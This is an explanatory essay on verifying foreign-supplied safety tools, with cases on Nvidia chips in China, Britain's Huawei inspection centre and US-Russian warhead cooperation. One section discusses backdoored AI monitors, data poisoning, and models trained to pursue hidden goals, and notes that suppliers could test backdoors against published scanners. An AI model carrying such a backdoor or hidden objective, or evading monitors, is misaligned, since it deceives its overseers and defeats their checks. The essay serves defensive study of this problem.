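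Some Chinese institutions have bought Nvidia chips rather than refuse them. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long-standing ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. Its cybersecurity school had signed two contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each. A Reuters review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records, cited in IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips*, found other universities and research institutes using restricted Nvidia chips.

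The purchases weaken the case that the whole Chinese government strongly feared Washington could track these chips or switch them off, but they don't show that the regulator was insincere. If Beijing believed this, it should especially want to keep the chips out of a military-linked cybersecurity school. But a university's purchasing office does not make national policy and may not share the regulator's fears. The two chips the university bought were for its management school, where a shutdown would do little harm. Users can also keep sensitive work off rented servers or run their own chips on an isolated network.

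Motives can also differ within one government. A security agency may raise a real concern, which a trade ministry may then use to protect domestic companies. This could also happen in the United States, where the government has for years accused Chinese companies such as Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI of posing security risks. Some of these companies compete with American firms, but that does not make the accusations false.

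A supplier can better judge whether a recipient's suspicion is sincere by making an offer that would address a real fear, such as letting the recipient's engineers examine the design or replace the parts they distrust. A sincere recipient should then become less suspicious, to the extent that its engineers could expect to find a backdoor, while a tactical one has reason to raise a new objection. Such an offer would be risky for Nvidia, because it would show its designs to a country that wants to build competing chips. The United States had the same difficulty with PALs, since it wanted to keep secret the details that could have reassured Pakistan.

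## What inspection can and cannot show

A supplier that expects the recipient to inspect a tool faces a higher risk of discovery if it adds a backdoor, and a clean result lowers the recipient's suspicion. A fairly crude test may be enough to deter the supplier, but it can take a very good one to reassure the recipient.

### How much a clean result proves

The lock inside a warhead was the hardest case for the decision rule, because the recipient should refuse it if it puts the chance of a backdoor above 1%. Suppose the recipient starts at 20% and runs a test that catches 80% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such locks, 20 would have a backdoor, and the test would catch 16 of them. The other 4 would pass along with the 80 clean locks, so the chance that a lock that passes has a backdoor is 4 in 84, or about 4.8%, which is still above the 1% limit.

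In general, if q is the starting suspicion and c is the share of backdoors that the test catches, the suspicion after a clean result is

q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

To get from 20% to 1%, the recipient needs a test that catches about 96% of backdoors.

| Starting suspicion | Suspicion after passing an 80% test | Catch rate needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 99% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 96% |
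| 5% | 1.04% | 81% |

Two tests that each catch 80% of backdoors would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but the misses are usually related, because a backdoor that one test misses may be hard for any test to find. If one backdoor in ten escapes every available test, a recipient that initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 20% can never get that estimate below about 2.4% by testing, however many tests it runs.

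The supplier is much easier to influence. In the earlier example, a backdoor with a 2% yearly discovery rate was worth 100 units to the supplier, and the supplier lost 150 if the backdoor was discovered. If the recipient tests the tool on delivery, a 40% chance of catching the backdoor is enough to cancel the supplier's expected gain. For a backdoor meant for wartime use, worth 213 units, that chance would have to be about 59%.

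The recipient doesn't know these figures, so it can't be sure that its test is good enough to deter the supplier, but it can expect a well-publicised inspection to deter some suppliers. Suppose the announcement alone reduces the number of backdoored locks from 20 in 100 to 5. A clean result on a test that catches 80% of backdoors then lowers the recipient's suspicion to 1.04%, which is almost low enough to accept the lock. However, the suppliers that still go ahead are likely to be those most confident of beating the test. If the test catches only 40% of their backdoors, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to about 3%.

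The recipient also has to know how good its test is. It can estimate this by having a separate team put harmless practice backdoors into copies of the tool and counting how many the inspectors find. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 96% of such backdoors, the inspectors would have to find 74 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor that team thought of.

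### From the chip to the program

Engineers can examine a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each under a microscope. This destroys the chip, so the recipient can examine only a sample and has to assume the rest are the same.

Sampling works well against a supplier that wants to disable a whole arsenal. If half of 200 locks contain a hidden switch and the recipient takes apart seven at random, the chance that at least one of the seven has the switch is over 99%. If only ten of the 200 locks contain it, the chance falls to about 31%. A few bad locks would do little to disable an arsenal, but one bad sensor might be enough to collect intelligence. The engineers must also recognise the switch when they see it.

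Software inspectors prefer to read the source code, the text that programmers write. They look for data the program sends unnecessarily, undocumented commands and code with no clear purpose. An engineer reading 200 lines an hour would need about three years to read a million lines, so inspectors use automatic scanners to decide where to look. A small, simple tool is much easier to check than one with many features.

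Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, can sometimes replace reading the code. But Bucknall and colleagues note that most existing methods work poorly on the very large programs people use in practice. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification requires a lock to open for the right code but doesn't rule out other ways to open it, a lock with a hidden second code could pass.

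Reading the source code is of little use if the device runs something else. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions the device runs, which are very hard for people to read. The recipient can check that the two match by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the supplier's binary. The binaries often differ even when the supplier is honest, because compilers may record the date, the names of folders or the order in which they processed the files. A reproducible build keeps these details constant, so anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit.

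If the binaries match, the inspectors know that they read the code the device will run. They still have to trust the compiler, but they can reduce that risk by repeating the check with an unrelated one. A match does not show that the source code is free of backdoors. A reproducible build of Dual EC would have reproduced the published constants that made the backdoor possible. The inspectors must also repeat the comparison for each software update.

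### Ten years of inspecting Huawei

Britain has tried this kind of inspection on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which British operators used in their telephone and broadband networks. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, had the final say over what the staff examined, and outside auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

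The centre shows what inspectors can learn when a foreign supplier lets them read its code for years, although the code is for telecoms equipment rather than a safety tool.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011 and failed. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought, so the centre could not rebuild the complete products. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds.

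For about six years, the inspectors could not confirm that the code they read was the code in British networks. During that period, the HCSEC Oversight Board still advised the government, in its *2016 Annual Report*, that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It later lowered its assessment to "limited assurance". According to a passage of a later report quoted by Commsrisk, the NCSC aimed for repeatable builds for every product in use, with routine checks. The eight matches in 2019 fell short of this because Huawei produced them as a special project for Britain.

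The centre found many serious flaws, including weak encryption, default passwords and errors attackers could use to crash equipment. Some Huawei programmers ignored the company's own rules for writing secure code. In 2019 the inspectors found faults in broadband equipment so serious that operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the risk, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. The number of reported flaws rose sharply that year, but the NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products.

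The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and it knew of no case in which anyone had exploited them in Britain. This judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, so the centre could still have missed a backdoor.

Bad code also makes it harder to tell a planted flaw from a mistake. Suppose 90% of equally complicated products without a backdoor contain a serious flaw, and every product with a backdoor does. An inspector who put the chance of a backdoor at 20% should then raise it to only about 22% after finding a serious flaw. The inspector can learn a lot about the product's quality this way but almost nothing about the supplier's intentions.

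The assurance was limited mainly because Huawei's engineering was poor. British operators used five versions of its 5G base station in 2019, and the centre had to examine each separately. Many products relied on an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's regular support. The NCSC could vouch for some equipment already in use because the centre understood the equipment's defects well, but the NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would write better code in future.

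Huawei corrected many individual faults the following year, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

By then American sanctions had made inspection harder. Huawei had begun replacing American components, and the centre expected to need more staff time and skill to examine the new hardware. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it doubted it could still give enough assurance about them. The government announced at the same time that Huawei equipment would have to leave Britain's 5G networks by 2027, although the centre had not publicly identified a backdoor.

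Huawei had also accepted a considerable risk by opening its code to a branch of GCHQ, an agency that also breaks into foreign communications. The centre normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as it told the NCSC and the affected operators. In rare cases of national importance, it could withhold the details from Huawei so that Britain could protect itself first, and it did so in 2019. A supplier might reasonably worry that an agency that knew about a flaw in advance would exploit it against the supplier's customers in other countries.

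### Why AI models are harder to inspect

Some AI safety tools are themselves AI models, such as a monitor that reads another model's output and raises an alarm. Inspectors can review the code that programmers write to train and run such a model, as they would any other software. But most of the model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them.

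Inspectors can read every weight and still not know how the model will behave. A conventional program may contain a line that makes it ignore a certain message, and a reviewer can find that line. In a neural network, the same behaviour may depend on millions of weights, each of which also affects many other behaviours. The effect of any one weight depends on the input and on the rest of the network.

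Running the model on test inputs reveals its behaviour more directly, but inspectors can't try every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words. Testing works well for failures that are common enough. If a monitor fails on one ordinary message in a million, inspectors who send it three million random messages have about a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But they could send billions and still miss a backdoor that responds only to a phrase nobody would normally write.

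Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, concludes that a backdoored model can pass the leading safety benchmarks, and that no certification can guarantee that even a medium-sized model is clean. His article argues for American rules on Chinese models, but the same difficulty applies to models from any country. Examining the training data may not reveal a backdoor either. He cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Inspectors could easily overlook so few among the millions used in training.

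Theorists had already shown that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results under assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. The first concerns inspectors who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. Any model can have a backdoored version that answers some inputs differently, and the inspectors could not find even one of those inputs with any feasible amount of computing.

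The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of model, even inspectors who can also see the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored version from a clean one. The proof does not extend to today's large language models, and neither result implies that every backdoor is undetectable. Inspectors may still catch a supplier that uses a cruder method. But the theorems do rule out a universal test that relies only on querying the model.

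More recent experiments show what inspectors can find under favourable conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The exercise involved only one model, and because the hidden goal affected much of the model's behaviour, it was easier to notice than a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a particular phrase.

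Microsoft researchers tackled that harder problem in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner looks for signs that a language model has memorised a trigger, the input that activates a backdoor, then tests the candidate triggers it finds. Users don't need to know the trigger or the resulting behaviour in advance. The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, many of them backdoored for the purpose. The scanner requires access to the model's files, and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, so it may miss one whose effects vary.

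Both experiments suggest that a recipient should insist on getting the weights, and the training data if possible. Neither gives a detection rate that would apply to a military tool, because both tested backdoors and goals made by other researchers. An intelligence service could test its backdoor against every published scanner before delivering the tool.

### Protection without detection

A recipient can sometimes make a backdoor useless without finding it. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the power of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), the Russian weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin recalled a worry that the measuring cables would pick up electromagnetic signals and reveal secrets about the device.

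The Soviet side found it hard even to explain the problem without revealing something secret. The two sides then realised that the measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the signal, so they filtered it out, and nobody had to prove that the Americans intended to collect it.

The same approach can work for other tools. A recipient can run test software on a computer with no outside connection, so that the software can't send the results to its supplier. It can also let a foreign monitor raise an alarm but have a separate domestic system decide whether to halt the drones. These measures make the tool less convenient and sometimes less useful. If a second system has to approve the halt, a malfunctioning drone may stop too late.

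Isolation does not protect against a monitor built to overlook some kinds of misbehaviour. To reduce that risk, the recipient could combine several monitors from unrelated suppliers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues, also proves that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it. The proof covers tasks in which the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and judging the behaviour of a military AI agent is very different from those tasks.

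### The price of letting the recipient look

How much a recipient can inspect depends on what the supplier shares. The alternatives to a sealed device are easier to trust, but each has its own drawbacks.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can check | Price for the supplier | Price for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept alone | The whole tool, since it builds its own | Low if the idea is simple | Development costs, and no practical know-how from the supplier |
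| Open code, with rewards for finding flaws | All the code, with help from outsiders | Third countries get the tool too | Attackers can study a tool it depends on |
| Help with a tool the recipient builds | Every part it makes | Exposes design details and know-how | Slower, and its questions reveal its weaknesses |
| Joint development | The parts its engineers worked on | Exposes its methods and staff | Exposes its own systems to the partner |

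Sharing only the concept worked for PALs. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar practice in cryptography, where countries agree on international standards but keep their own secure implementations. If the design contains unexplained constants, as Dual EC did, the recipient should choose its own values for them.

A government that receives only a description of a safety tool still has to build it, and the supplier's engineers may know about faults that the description doesn't mention. Without their help, the government might build a lock that sometimes refuses the correct code. It would then have avoided a small risk of a backdoor by accepting a larger risk of ordinary failure.

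Open code attracts more inspectors, especially if the partners pay the bug bounties that Bucknall and colleagues suggest. But a bounty has to compete with what an intelligence service or a criminal might pay for the same discovery. Enough people must also have the skill and interest to look, which is more likely for a widely used AI testing program than for software that only two armies use.

The discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024 shows both the strength and the weakness of open code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test computer were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data compression program found on many Linux systems. He found it about five weeks after the first affected version came out, before most systems had installed that version. Because the code was open, he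 could investigate without anyone's permission and publish the evidence. But chance played a large part in the discovery, and nobody has publicly identified the contributor who added the backdoor under the name Jia Tan. If a state was responsible, it has so far avoided most of the consequences of discovery.

States also cannot publish the designs of many nuclear tools. The design of a warhead lock, for example, could help a thief defeat it. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar difficulty with AI verification devices built into chips, since developing them could require detailed knowledge of each side's hardware. They mention proposals for devices that would work with any chip design, which might avoid some of this disclosure.

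### Joint work on Russian and American warheads

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) is the fullest example of rivals working together on weapons safety. It grew out of a December 1992 visit to the United States, when Russian specialists told their hosts that some cooperation might help them dismantle warheads safely. Russia was then moving many warheads, and its laboratories were short of money.

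The U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) strictly limited their cooperation. Participants could exchange only unclassified information, and some of that had to stay within a small group. A joint committee had to approve the programme by consensus, so either country could block a project. The recipient of technical information could not sue the other side if using it caused damage. Either government could leave with six months' notice.

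According to Hecker's participants, the early work covered accident-resistant containers, transport and emergency response. The Americans delivered railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. So Russia, like Pakistan, accepted foreign equipment for use around its warheads. At a workshop in 2000, American specialists explained how to use a solvent to remove explosives stuck to other warhead parts, and a Russian participant said the United States had "given us a gift". Russian chemists could test this method themselves.

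The partners came closest to exchanging a safety tool when each laboratory tested the other's system for monitoring a warhead in its container. Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, sent its T-1 system to VNIIA, a Russian institute, and VNIIA sent its system, AMIS, to Sandia. The tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job.

Russia then developed AMIS further with American support. It tested versions for storage sites, vehicles and trains at a Defence Ministry research centre near St Petersburg, and later used some of the technology at its military facilities. Russian engineers had seen how the American system performed, but Russia relied on the one they had built. The accounts contain no record of either side searching the other's system for backdoors. The exchange is therefore evidence that this arrangement can work, but it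 is not evidence that the devices were free of backdoors.

The participants describe the work warmly, as is natural for people who helped create it, but they also describe its difficulties. Security agencies on both sides had to approve discussions of sensitive subjects. The United States paid for most of the joint work, and Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF, one of Russia's two main weapons design laboratories, compared the unequal funding to the sword of Damocles. Russian officials also expected fast American computers, but the US State and Commerce Departments would not allow the transfer, which caused resentment for years.

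The agreement took effect in June 1995, and the two governments renewed it in 2000. They also widened it to cover dismantling warheads, including ways for one country to confirm that the other had taken them apart. That brought the specialists closer to design secrets. Russian authorities rejected a project to model dismantlement on a computer, and in 2003 officials told the Russian laboratories not to sign new contracts.

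The agreement expired in 2005. Participants give different reasons, including tighter Russian security, new American demands about legal liability and the growing number of laboratories and subjects involved. Several Americans thought the programme had lost its focus on safety. By then the specialists had developed techniques for confirming dismantlement, but neither government has used them in practice.
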